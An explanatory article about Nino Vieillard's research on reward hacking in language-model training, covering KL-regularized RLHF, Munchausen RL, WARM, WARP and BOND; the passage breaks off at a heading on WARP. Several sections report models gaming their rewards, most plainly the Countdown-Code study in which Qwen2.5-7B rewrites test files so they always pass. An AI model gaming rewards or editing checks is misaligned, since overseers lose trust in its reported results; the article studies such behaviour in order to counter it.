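# Nino Vieillard's work on reward hacking: WARM, WARP, BOND and the Gemma models

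## From reinforcement learning theory to language models

Nino Vieillard is a machine learning researcher at Google DeepMind. He began with the mathematics of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, and since 2023 has worked mostly on training language models. Much of this later work concerns reward hacking, which happens when a model scores well by exploiting errors in its reward without doing what its designers wanted. He coauthored WARM, a 2024 method that averages the weights of several reward models; two related training methods, WARP and BOND; and technical reports on Gemma, Google's family of open models.

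In 2020 Vieillard gave two affiliations, Google Research's Brain team and the Université de Lorraine in Nancy. That suggests a doctorate shared between the company and the university, though the byline mentions no degree. Matthieu Geist, a regular coauthor in those years and a professor of applied mathematics at Lorraine, went to Google Brain in Paris on secondment in September 2018, according to the profile *Matthieu Geist*. Another regular coauthor, Olivier Pietquin, was Google Brain's first hire in France and led research on reinforcement learning there, according to Earth Species Project's profile *Olivier Pietquin*. Google merged Brain into Google DeepMind in 2023, and Google DeepMind's job advertisement *Research Scientist, Pretraining, Gemma* places a Gemma team in Paris. The group behind these papers is therefore probably based in Paris, though Vieillard's own location is inferred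 from that of his colleagues.

DBLP's bibliography for Nino Vieillard, current to December 2025, lists 15 conference papers, all coauthored. He is first author of five, the last from 2022, but of none of the listed language model papers. The opinions about reward hacking in those papers belong to the coauthors jointly.

### How RLHF works

Most of the later papers build on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a language model that already writes passable answers because it was pre-trained on a large body of text and then trained on example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

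The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Many repetitions give a set of preference pairs. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to turn a prompt x and an answer y into a single number r(x, y). They usually assume the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the chance that a person prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores:

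$$P(y^+ \text{ preferred to } y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If the first answer scores 1 point higher, its chance rises to about 73%, and if it scores 3 points higher, to about 95%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability for the answer the person chose, so training pushes that answer's score up relative to the rejected one. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every answer to a prompt would leave it unchanged.

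The language model is now the policy, a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. In each training round, the policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that answers that score better than expected become more probable.

If the algorithm pursued the score alone, the policy could drift a long way from ordinary language. Developers therefore subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The policy pays for moving away from a fixed model called the anchor, usually the SFT model it started from:

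$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{anchor}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

The KL term is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the anchor's, averaged over the policy's own answers. The coefficient β sets the weight of this penalty. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) generalizes this to decisions made over several steps, with a separate penalty at each step and 1/η in place of β. In a language model, the steps are tokens, the word fragments that the model produces one at a time.

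This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{anchor}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this formula turns the objective into β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π\*. The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π\*.

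The best policy's probability for each answer is proportional to the anchor's probability multiplied by an exponential of the reward. Suppose the anchor gives one answer a probability of 90% and another 10%, and the second scores two points higher. The second answer's probability rises to about 45% with β = 1 and to about 86% with β = 0.5. No one can compute Z for a real language model, because that would mean summing over every possible answer, so training only approximates the solution. The formula is still useful as a target, and BOND uses it.

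Best-of-N sampling is a cruder way to use a reward model. The system generates N answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The policy's weights don't change, so the method needs no training beyond the reward model's, but every reply takes N generations.

### Why an imperfect reward model invites hacking

A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons. Some labels are wrong, and annotators often disagree. The resulting errors may be small on answers like those in the training pairs, but as the policy trains, it starts to write kinds of answers that nobody compared.

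Reward model errors that are harmless in a neutral test become harmful once something optimizes against them. An answer can earn a high score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and training raises its probability either way. In the closed-form solution, overrating one answer by δ multiplies its odds by exp(δ/β) compared with what the true reward would have produced. An error of one point multiplies the odds by about 7 when β is 0.5, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Best-of-N has a similar problem, since drawing more answers makes it more likely that the winner was selected because of an error.

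The KL penalty limits the damage, because an answer that the anchor almost never gives stays rare unless its score is enormous. But the penalty applies to real improvements as much as to exploits, so a large β protects against the reward model's errors and also gives up much of what it got right. Methods that improve the reward model itself, or change how the policy moves away from the anchor, could therefore help.

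### Averaging out errors

Before his work on language models, Vieillard and his coauthors studied what KL penalties do in reinforcement learning generally. The main theoretical result is in *Leverage the Average* (Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues, 2020), which they presented as a talk at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference.

An agent acts over many steps and keeps an estimate q(s, a) of the total future reward it will collect if it takes action a in situation s. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. In approximate value iteration, the agent repeatedly shifts its policy toward the actions with the highest estimated value, then recomputes the estimates from the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next situation. Each recomputation adds an error, because the agent sees only samples and its neural network does not fit them perfectly.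 In the plain version of the algorithm, these errors accumulate.

Now add a KL penalty that holds each new policy close to the previous one, with strength τ. The solution has the same form as in RLHF, except that the previous policy serves as the anchor:

$$\pi_{k+1} \propto \pi_k \exp(q_k/\tau)$$

The previous policy came from the one before it in the same way. Unrolling the recursion from a uniform starting policy gives

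$$\pi_{k+1} \propto \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{j=0}^{k} q_j\Big)$$

so the policy depends on the sum of all past value estimates, or equivalently on their average multiplied by their number. An overestimate in one round can cancel an underestimate in another. The error bound makes this precise. Write q\* for the value of the best possible policy, q with subscript π_k for the true value of the policy after k rounds, ε_j for the error made in round j, r_max for the largest reward and |A| for the number of actions. Then

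$$\|q^* - q_{\pi_k}\|_\infty \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big\|\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\varepsilon_j\Big\|_\infty + \frac{4}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\frac{r_{\max}+\tau\ln|A|}{k}$$

The double bars with the infinity sign mean the largest absolute value over all situations and actions. The second term shrinks as training goes on. The first contains the size of the average error, whereas the classical bound contains a discounted sum of the sizes of the separate errors. If the errors alternate between +1 and −1, their average goes to zero, but the classical error term does not shrink because each error has size 1. The multiplier is also smaller, because it grows with the effective planning horizon, 1/(1−γ), rather than with the square of that horizon. For γ = 0.99, the multiplier is about 100, compared with about 10,000 in the classical bound.

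The NeurIPS meta-review of *Leverage the Average* (2020) called the linear dependence on the horizon a significant result and noted that the method converges when errors are independent and average to zero, whereas standard approximate methods are not guaranteed to.

This result applies only partly to RLHF. The theorem deals with errors in estimating value and assumes that the reward itself is correct. If a reward model overrates long answers, it does so in every round, and averaging over rounds preserves the mistake. The penalty is also different. A policy tied only to its predecessor can move any distance in small steps, whereas RLHF penalizes the policy's whole distance from a fixed anchor. The idea that averaging helps when errors differ from one another does carry over, and WARM later applies it to reward models.

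### Munchausen reinforcement learning

The update in *Leverage the Average* is also hard to apply in practice. It multiplies the previous policy by an exponential, which an agent using neural networks cannot do exactly without storing every policy it has had. Approximating the update introduces a new kind of error that the theorem does not cover.

Vieillard, Pietquin and Geist (2020), in *Munchausen Reinforcement Learning*, found a way round this that takes one extra term. They add to the reward the scaled logarithm of the probability that the agent's own policy gives to the action it took:

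$$r_t \;\longrightarrow\; r_t + \alpha\tau \ln \pi(a_t|s_t)$$

The method is named after Baron Munchausen, who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. The intuition starts from a perfect policy, which would give the right action probability 1, whose logarithm is 0, and every other action probability 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity. Adding this logarithm to the reward would penalize every other action infinitely and leave the best policy unchanged. The agent doesn't have a perfect policy, so it adds the logarithm of the probability under its current policy instead.

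The extra term adds an implicit KL penalty. The modified algorithm provably produces the same sequence of policies as one with an explicit KL penalty of strength ατ toward the previous policy, plus a bonus of strength (1−α)τ for keeping the policy random. For α = 1, this follows from rewriting the update in terms of a shifted value, q′ = q − τ ln π, which makes the KL divergence between successive policies appear. The agent never has to compute that divergence, because its policy is a softmax of the current value network (each action's probability is proportional to exp(q/τ)), which is exact when there is a finite list of actions. The bound from *Leverage the Average* therefore applies to deep networks too, with all the network's inaccuracy included in the ε terms.

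They tested the idea on 60 Atari games, training each agent for 200 million frames and averaging over three random seeds. A score of 0% matches random play and 100% matches a human player. The standard agent, DQN, reached a median of 71% and a mean of 228%. The Munchausen version, M-DQN, reached 124% and 340%, and beat DQN on 53 of the 60 games. The same change to a stronger agent, IQN, raised its median from 139% to 165% and its mean from 441% to 563%. Both scores were higher than those of Rainbow, then the leading agent of its class, which had a median of 150% and a mean of 414%.

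The comparison with DQN somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because M-DQN also uses a newer optimizer, Adam. Vieillard and colleagues found that DQN with Adam alone was already competitive with C51, a much more elaborate agent. M-DQN still did better than DQN with Adam, and clearly better than an otherwise identical agent without the Munchausen term, so the added logarithm accounts for part of the gain. According to the NeurIPS meta-review of *Munchausen Reinforcement Learning* (2020), reviewers were split, with scores of 7, 7, 5 and 5, and their remaining doubts were about the significance of the theory. The area chair accepted the paper largely because a simple change had brought a large improvement.

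### A worked example: summaries that the article supports

By 2023 the same circle of researchers was applying these tools to text. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023), Roit, Ferret and 17 co-authors, including Vieillard, tried to stop a model from including claims in a news summary that are not in the article. The setup matches RLHF, with a policy, an imperfect learned reward and a KL penalty toward a supervised anchor, except that the reward does not come from human preferences.

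The reward is a textual entailment classifier, a model that estimates the probability that one text follows from another. The authors took an existing one with 11 billion parameters. The article is the premise, the summary is the hypothesis, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability of entailment. It arrives only at the last token, because the classifier needs a complete sentence. At every token the policy also receives the logarithm of the anchor's probability for that token divided by its own, which on average is the KL penalty. A weight α mixes the two:

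$$r = (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{entailment}} + \alpha\, r_{\text{KL}}$$

In the notation of RLHF, β is α/(1−α). The exponential in the closed-form solution cancels the logarithm in the reward, so the ideal policy multiplies the anchor's probability for a summary by the entailment probability raised to the power 1/β. That power is 9 for α = 0.1 and 4 for α = 0.2. Suppose the anchor assigns the same probability to two summaries, and the classifier gives one twice the entailment probability of the other. The ideal policy then makes the better-supported summary 512 times as likely as the other under the weaker penalty (α = 0.1) and 16 times as likely under the stronger one (α = 0.2).

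Training began from T5, a Google language model, after supervised fine-tuning on XSum, a dataset of some 200,000 BBC articles. The first sentence of each article is removed and used as its summary. That sentence often contains facts found nowhere else in the article, so a model trained on XSum learns to make up facts. The policy wrote summaries, the classifier scored them, and a second network learned to predict the expected reward so that the algorithm could tell better summaries from worse ones. This process needed no reference summaries. Human raters then judged summaries of 100 test articles. Three raters judged each summary, and they were told to answer "no" if they found even a slight flaw.

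| Model (11 billion parameters) | Entailed, by the classifier | ROUGE-1 | Length in tokens | Raters: supported by article | Raters: salient | Raters: concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 63.9% | 45.3 | 21.7 | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% |
| Supervised, unsupported examples removed | 74.5% | 43.8 | 20.7 | 31.3% | 61.3% | 34.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.2 | 83.2% | 44.8 | 20.1 | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% |
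| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.1 | 94.7% | 41.8 | 17.7 | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% |

ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with the reference, fell under the weaker penalty, as might be expected when summaries become more faithful. A lower score does not necessarily mean a worse summary, because raters found only 23.6% of the XSum references supported by their articles. Raters also thought the α = 0.1 summaries were better on salience and conciseness. The two reinforcement learning runs also differ in sampling temperature, which controls how random the policy's choices are. When the authors varied the two settings separately, a weaker penalty gave higher entailment, lower ROUGE and shorter summaries.

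The classifier is both the reward and a measure of success in this experiment, so its scores in the first column of the table prove little without the raters' judgments. With α = 0.1, the classifier accepted 31 percentage points more summaries than it did for the supervised model, and raters accepted 29 points more, so most of what the policy learned seems to have been real. With α = 0.2, the increases were 19 and 12 points. A comparison with an earlier RLHF system on Reddit posts is weaker evidence because it used no raters and scored the entailment policy on its own reward, where it got 99.4% against 94.6%. Its lead was smaller on an independent question-answering metric, 77.6 against 74.2.

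The classifier still accepted far more summaries than the raters did, 95% against 57%. Roit and colleagues looked at 39 summaries from the α = 0.1 policy that a majority of raters had rejected. Of these, 28 contained a small invented detail such as a name, a number or a job title. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador. He had been an ambassador, but the article did not mention it. The classifier had accepted most of these, possibly because it drew on facts from its own training instead of the article. Further training against this reward would not remove errors that the classifier accepts, because the reward does not penalize them.

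The policy also learned to avoid unsupported claims by writing less. The paper examines 60 cases from the α = 0.2 run in which the classifier's verdict on a summary flipped during training, mostly from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them the policy had dropped a detail, such as the offence for which the police had arrested two people. Dropping details can be good editing, but in the smallest model, with 220 million parameters, it became reward hacking, as the summaries shrank to about half the length of the references while the entailment score kept its gains. Models of 770 million and 11 billion parameters barely changed their summary length under the same settings. The paper suggests that larger policies can satisfy both parts of the reward at once, and that a larger anchor gives lower probability to uninformative summaries, so the KL penalty has a stronger effect. The small model's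 summaries collapsed even though it had the stronger of the two penalties throughout.

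## WARM: averaging the weights of reward models

WARM (weight averaged reward models) trains several reward models on the same preferences and averages their parameters into one network. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) designed it to counter two problems they blame for reward hacking.

One problem is distribution shift, the growing gap between the answers in the preference pairs and those the policy writes. On unfamiliar text, a reward model may rely on features that happened to accompany good answers in its training data, and its scores tend to become more extreme. Developers cannot easily spot this beforehand, because accuracy on held-out pairs from the original dataset is a poor predictor of accuracy on other data.

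The other is inconsistent labels. Annotators who are tired or facing a hard question rely on simple signs such as length, bullet points or politeness. The annotators for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A large network can memorize the mistaken labels along with the correct ones.

A prediction ensemble, which runs several reward models and averages their scores, reduces errors that differ from model to model, but it takes more compute than a single model. Fu and Xue (2025), in *UMM-RM*, timed an ensemble of four small reward models at 1,544 milliseconds per batch, against 382 for one. WARM also needs several training runs, but afterwards it takes no more compute to use than a single reward model.

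### From several reward models to one

The procedure starts from an SFT model. Developers replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train that layer alone before anything else. They then launch M separate training runs on the same preference pairs and average the resulting parameters φ₁ to φ_M:

$$\phi_{\text{WARM}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i$$

Averaging only helps if the runs differ, so each run uses a different data order. The learning rate varies between 0.00001 and 0.0001, and the dropout rate (the share of the network that training randomly switches off at each step) is 5% or 10%. Runs can also start from different checkpoints of the same SFT run, saved after 8,000, 10,000 or 12,000 steps.

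It is surprising that averaging parameters works at all. Two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, and averaging them number by number would then blend units that do unrelated jobs. Networks fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model avoid this because they stay close to their common starting point. Their weights usually have a property called linear mode connectivity. Write Acc(φ) for the share of pairs in which a reward model with parameters φ scores the preferred answer higher. Then for every λ between 0 and 1,

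$$\mathrm{Acc}\big((1-\lambda)\phi_1+\lambda\phi_2\big) \;\ge\; (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{Acc}(\phi_1)+\lambda\,\mathrm{Acc}(\phi_2)$$

A model that blends the weights of two others is at least as accurate as the same blend of their accuracies. This has been observed in trained networks but not proved in general. Earlier research found that it fails for networks trained from scratch, even when they start from the same random weights. Ramé and colleagues checked that it holds for reward models. They also tried averaging checkpoints from a single run, which takes less compute, but the gain was smaller because the checkpoints were too alike.

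Model soups (2022) averaged the weights of fine-tuned image classifiers, and DiWA (2022) used more varied training runs to cope with distribution shift. Rewarded soups (2023) averaged policies trained on different rewards. WARM was the first method to average reward models.

### Averaging weights and averaging scores

To a first approximation, the averaged network gives the same score as a prediction ensemble. Take two models, call the midpoint of their parameters φ̄ and half the difference between them δ. Expanding the score r around the midpoint, the terms linear in δ cancel, which leaves

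$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[r_{\phi_1}+r_{\phi_2}\big]-r_{\bar\phi} \;\approx\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. If the two models are close, the right-hand side is tiny. In tests on unfamiliar summaries the two methods' accuracy curves nearly coincided, and all of the accuracies lay between about 75.8% and 76.5%.

Weight averaging and ensembling performed differently when Ramé and colleagues flipped 25% of the training labels. In one of their examples, the reward models matched 45% to 49% of the flipped labels. A model unaffected by the flips, and as accurate on those pairs as on validation pairs, would have matched only about 23%, so the models had memorized many of the wrong labels. The weight average matched fewer of the flipped labels than the ensemble did. It was also slightly less accurate than the ensemble on correctly labelled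 training pairs, but more accurate on unfamiliar pairs.

A simplified model offers an explanation. Suppose an answer contains separate features, where feature j has strength |z_j|², and each training run either learns a feature or misses it. Let f_j be 1 if the run learns feature j and 0 if it doesn't, and let p_j be the chance that it does. The network has two layers. One extracts features and the other weighs them, and both use only the features that the run has learned. For an answer with label y (+1 for good, −1 for bad), one run gives the score

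$$r \approx y\sum_j f_j\cdot f_j\,|z_j|^2 = y\sum_j f_j\,|z_j|^2$$

because f_j² equals f_j when f_j is 0 or 1. An ensemble averages this score over many runs, which replaces f_j with p_j. Weight averaging instead averages each layer separately. Each layer's average tends to p_j, and the score multiplies the two:

$$r_{\text{ensemble}} \to y\sum_j p_j\,|z_j|^2, \qquad r_{\text{averaged}} \to y\sum_j p_j^2\,|z_j|^2$$

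Averaging the weights in effect connects the layer that extracts features in one run to the layer that weighs them in another, so a feature counts fully only if both runs learned it. If all features are equally strong, a feature that 90% of runs learn gets a weight of 0.9 in an ensemble and 0.81 after weight averaging, while one that 20% of runs learn gets 0.2 and 0.04. The common feature therefore outweighs the rare one by 4.5 to 1 in the ensemble and by about 20 to 1 in the averaged model.

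Those figures are limits for a very large number of runs. For a finite M, the same assumptions give an expected weight of p² + p(1−p)/M, so much of the effect needs more than two models:

| Chance that a run learns the feature | Ensemble | Weight average, M = 2 | Weight average, M = 6 | Weight average, large M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
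| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Memorized label errors tend to be rare features because each run memorizes different ones, and this would explain the results with flipped labels. But the formula weights a feature by how often runs learn it, regardless of whether it is good. It shrinks a subtle sign of quality that one run in five picks up as much as it shrinks noise, and it keeps the full weight of a bias that every run learns. Ramé and colleagues warn that if each reward model relies mainly on summary length, WARM probably will too.

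The derivation is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size, because real features overlap and real networks learn them to varying degrees. The size also depends on depth, since the exponent would be L with L layers instead of two.

### What the experiments found

All the experiments used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with short summaries. The reward models were PaLM-XXS, a small version of Google's PaLM language model. A much larger version, PaLM-L, supplied the preference labels in place of people. To test the reward models under distribution shift, Ramé and colleagues built a set of 92,000 pairs of summaries written by other PaLM models, some of them already trained with RLHF. They trained ten reward models and ranked them by accuracy on this set. WARM with M = 6 averages the weights of the top six.

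They scored the resulting summaries with a control reward model, which was larger, separately pre-trained, and 80.1% accurate on the 92,000 pairs. They also used PaLM-L to choose the better of two summaries.

In best-of-N sampling, the SFT models generated 8 or 1,000 summaries per post and the reward model selected one. WARM's selections got a higher control reward than those of the two best single reward models or an ensemble of the two. PaLM-L preferred WARM's selection to a random summary in up to 92.5% of cases. Even with N = 1,000, the KL divergence from the SFT model was only about 6, and results were still improving.

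Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further, to KL divergences in the hundreds, and reward hacking was plain there because the control reward rose and then collapsed. With WARM, it rose higher and collapsed later. An ensemble of two reward models did clearly worse than WARM with the same two. WARM also stayed ahead when 25% of the labels were flipped. WARM worked best with a weaker KL penalty than a single reward model needed, so the policy could move further from its anchor before hacking outweighed the improvement.

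In the main result, a policy trained for 3,500 steps with WARM at M = 6 beat one trained for 3,000 steps with the top-ranked single reward model, with PaLM-L preferring the WARM policy's summaries 79.4% of the time. Averaging all ten reward models delayed hacking further but did not raise the peak any higher, possibly because the last four were less accurate.

The evidence that WARM improves on a single reward model without needing more compute to run is fairly strong, at least for this task. The evidence that it beats an ensemble is weaker, since Ramé and colleagues tested ensembles only at M = 2, to save computation. An ensemble of six might have closed some of the gap. The baseline in the 79.4% comparison also may not have been the best single model, since the second-ranked reward model did better than the first in one best-of-N test. The ranking also used 92,000 labelled pairs from the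 shifted distribution, which a developer facing a new kind of text would not have.

It matters more that PaLM-L both labelled the training pairs and judged the policies. If it is biased towards longer summaries, the reward models learn that bias, the policy exploits it, and PaLM-L gives the resulting summaries high ratings. Ramé and colleagues cite earlier work in which labels from a language model did about as well as human ones, but no people rated these summaries.

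### Errors that every reward model shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google studied such common errors in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), which appeared a few weeks before WARM. They pre-trained the T5 language model five times at each of three sizes and turned each copy into five reward models per task. The 25 reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate on familiar data, but they disagreed on the policy's own outputs, especially when they came from different pre-training runs.

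Ensembles that spanned different pre-training runs therefore worked better. In best-of-N sampling on TL;DR with the largest reward models, the summaries chosen by such an ensemble beat the SFT model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble from a single pre-training run and 85.3% for a single reward model on average. WARM cannot combine models from different pre-training runs, because averaging weights requires shared pre-training.

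Even the more varied ensembles did not prevent some kinds of reward hacking. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of its answers containing lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%. On TL;DR, summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. When the reward was factual consistency, as in the work of Roit and colleagues, summaries became shorter and gave fewer numbers. Every member of each ensemble rewarded these habits, because the reward models all extrapolated in the same wrong direction far from their training data. WARM was also tested on TL;DR, but its results include only rewards and win rates, not summary lengths, so they don't show whether its policies also wrote longer summaries.

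Eisenstein and colleagues also used two evaluators. One was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, while the other, a prompted PaLM 2 model, was not. The PaLM 2 evaluator detected more hacking. An evaluator that shares its preferences with the reward model can thus make a policy look better than it is, which is relevant to PaLM-L's double role.

A standard formula shows how shared errors limit averaging. If each reward model's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of M scores has error variance

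$$\sigma^2\Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}\Big)$$

With ρ = 0.5, averaging two models removes 25% of the variance, six remove 42% and ten remove 45%, but adding more models can never remove more than half. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that when a reward is close to the true one on the base model's answers, gains from optimizing it carry over to the true reward, and uses this to derive how quickly enlarging an ensemble helps. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) analyses averaging through covariance, but does not treat covariance as capturing everything an optimizer can exploit.

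Using models from different developers does not guarantee enough variety either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on school mathematics problems, using the averaged verdicts of four language models from different families as the reward. The policy's accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward kept rising.

### Later tests and other defences

Independent tests of WARM have given less favourable results than the original paper, though none repeats its setup. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF, collecting new preferences and training a new reward model each time. Averaging the weights of the successive reward models worked about as well as averaging their scores or using the latest one. Training one reward model on all the preferences collected so far did better. The reward models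 in this study had only 70 to 160 million parameters and were each trained on different data, whereas WARM trains all of its models on the same preference pairs.

Fu and Xue compared WARM with their own method, which copies parts of one network into eight parallel "experts", trains them and averages them back together. Their version of WARM averaged three 1.1-billion-parameter reward models trained with different learning rates. A 13-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judgment. When trained with four or six experts active at a time, their method generally scored higher than WARM during reinforcement learning, though they show WARM's result only as a curve, without numbers. Against a plain prediction ensemble, the six-expert version had a small advantage, winning 22.0% of head-to-head comparisons, losing 17.6% and tying the rest.

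*Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports that the share of biased answers rose during reinforcement learning with WARM and with two other defences, because all three reward models scored biased answers above unbiased ones.

Other researchers have gone after distribution shift and shared biases more directly. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the reward model at intervals on the old preference pairs, but give more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. If π₁ is the SFT model that wrote the pairs and π the current policy, the weight of a pair is

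$$w = \frac{\pi(y^+|x)\,\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_1(y^+|x)\,\pi_1(y^-|x)}$$

This method needs no new labels and beat standard RLHF on TL;DR and a chatbot task. But the weights can vary enormously, which makes the estimates noisy.

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) edits a reward model after training. The model's last layer computes the score by multiplying the network's internal representation of an answer by a fixed vector. HARVE takes pairs in which the reward model prefers a flawed answer to a good one, finds the direction in which the two representations differ, and removes that direction from the vector. Before the edit, the eight open reward models tested chose correctly in 67.5% to 84.1% of cases on average, and each had at least one weak category. Across the eight models, the edit raised the share of correct choices in the targeted categories by 21.1 percentage points. Unlike averaging,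 this method can remove a bias that every training run would learn, but someone has to find examples of the bias first.

### When a program gives the reward

All these defences assume a learned reward model. Developers now also train language models on mathematics and programming tasks where a program checks the answer. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that these checks are still narrow. A program that checks only the final answer cannot distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess, and a model with access to the test files may rewrite them.

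*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment to measure this. The model must combine given numbers into a target using arithmetic. It can edit both the file for its solution and the file containing the test. The reward depends on whether the test passes, while a separate check, hidden from the model, records whether the arithmetic is right.

When eight models went straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the others, with supervision, on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which involved cheating. After reinforcement learning, two of these models cheated in over 96% of final tests, although Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero. One of the two, Qwen2.5-7B, cheated almost entirely by rewriting the test so that it always passed.

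WARM does not apply here because there are no reward models to average, and running several copies of the test would not help if the model can edit them all. The usual screening of training examples did not help either, because Khalifa and colleagues kept every solution that passed the test, including those that cheated.

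## WARP and BOND: changing how the policy is trained

Vieillard and his colleagues released WARP (weight averaged rewarded policies) and BOND (best-of-N distillation) in June and July 2024. Both methods change how the policy moves away from its starting point during training. Unlike WARM, which improves only the reward model, they use the reward model as it is.

WARP and BOND both address the trade-off in setting the KL penalty. A strong penalty limits the reward, while a weak one lets the policy hack the reward, forget skills from pre-training and give less varied answers.

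Researchers compare methods by plotting average reward against KL divergence from the SFT model. A training run starts at a KL of zero and traces a curve up and to the right. The better method has the higher curve, because it gets more reward at the same KL. The points that no other point beats on both reward and KL form the Pareto front. Reward usually rises more slowly as KL grows. Earlier experiments cited in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) found that reward grew with the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the gain takes about four times the KL.

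The reward in these plots usually comes from the same model that scored the policy during training, so a policy can move up the plot by hacking the reward.

### WARP's three merges

Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, average weights at three points in a training cycle. The first merge replaces the fixed anchor with an exponential moving average of the policy's own weights, updated at every training step:

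$$\theta_{\text{anchor}} \leftarrow (1-\mu)\,\theta_{\text{anchor}} + \mu\,\theta_{\text{policy}}, \qquad \mu = 0.01$$

After 100 steps, the SFT model still makes up about 37% of the anchor, and after 500 steps less than 1%. The penalty therefore ties the policy to the SFT model less and less as training goes on. Much as in *Leverage the Average*, it limits how fast the policy can move away from that model, but not how far it can eventually move.

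For the second merge, developers train M policies separately from the same starting model, each with its own moving anchor. The runs differ only in the order of the prompts. Write δ₁ and δ₂ for the changes that two runs made to the starting weights, and Ω for the angle between them. Spherical interpolation combines them as

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{init}} + \frac{\sin[(1-\lambda)\Omega]}{\sin\Omega}\,\delta_1 + \frac{\sin[\lambda\Omega]}{\sin\Omega}\,\delta_2$$

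with λ = ½ for an equal mix, separately in each layer. In the Gemma experiments the angles were close to 90°, whereas supervised fine-tuning typically gives 40° to 80°. At 90°, each change gets a weight of 0.71, compared with 0.5 in a plain average. The plain average shrinks the combined change to 71% of the length of either one, which pulls the model back towards its start. It mostly lowers the KL divergence, while spherical interpolation keeps the full length and gets more reward at a slightly higher KL.

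Part of that advantage comes from taking a longer step. If the two changes are perpendicular and equally long, the spherical merge's step is √2 times the plain average's. When Ramé and colleagues lengthened the plain average's step, it did as well as spherical interpolation at low KL but still fell behind at high KL.

The formula merges only two policies, so larger groups are merged by adding one policy at a time. With three perpendicular changes, the first two each get a mixing weight of 0.61 and the last gets 0.5. Ramé and colleagues call this way of extending the formula "certainly suboptimal", although their results varied little between repeats. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company model made by merging three specialized models in two spherical merges. Its developers searched for the mixing weights by trial and error and have no general rule for choosing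 them for other models.

The third merge interpolates from the merged policy back towards the starting model:

$$\theta_\eta = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{\text{init}} + \eta\,\theta_{\text{merged}}$$

Lowering η from 1 to 0 traces a curve on the reward-KL plot without any further training. Along this curve, the KL divergence falls proportionally faster than the gain in reward, which makes the trade-off favorable. At η = 0.3, the paper's theory predicts at most 30% of the merged policy's KL and at least 30% of its gain in reward. This prediction assumes that the model's outputs change roughly in proportion to its weights and that the reward curve has the shape observed in experiments.

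The model at η = 0.3 then becomes the starting point for another cycle. That value worked better than 0.5 below a KL of about 65, but worse at high KL.

Training this way takes a lot of computation. The main experiment trained two policies in each of five cycles, for 9,000, 7,000, 7,000, 5,000 and 5,000 steps per policy. The total was 66,000 steps, over seven times as many as a single run of 9,000. The runs within a cycle can go in parallel, and the final model takes no more computation to use than any other of its size. Ramé and colleagues regard the extra training computation as "a feature rather than a bug", because it lets developers use more computing power to improve alignment.

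### WARP on Gemma 7B

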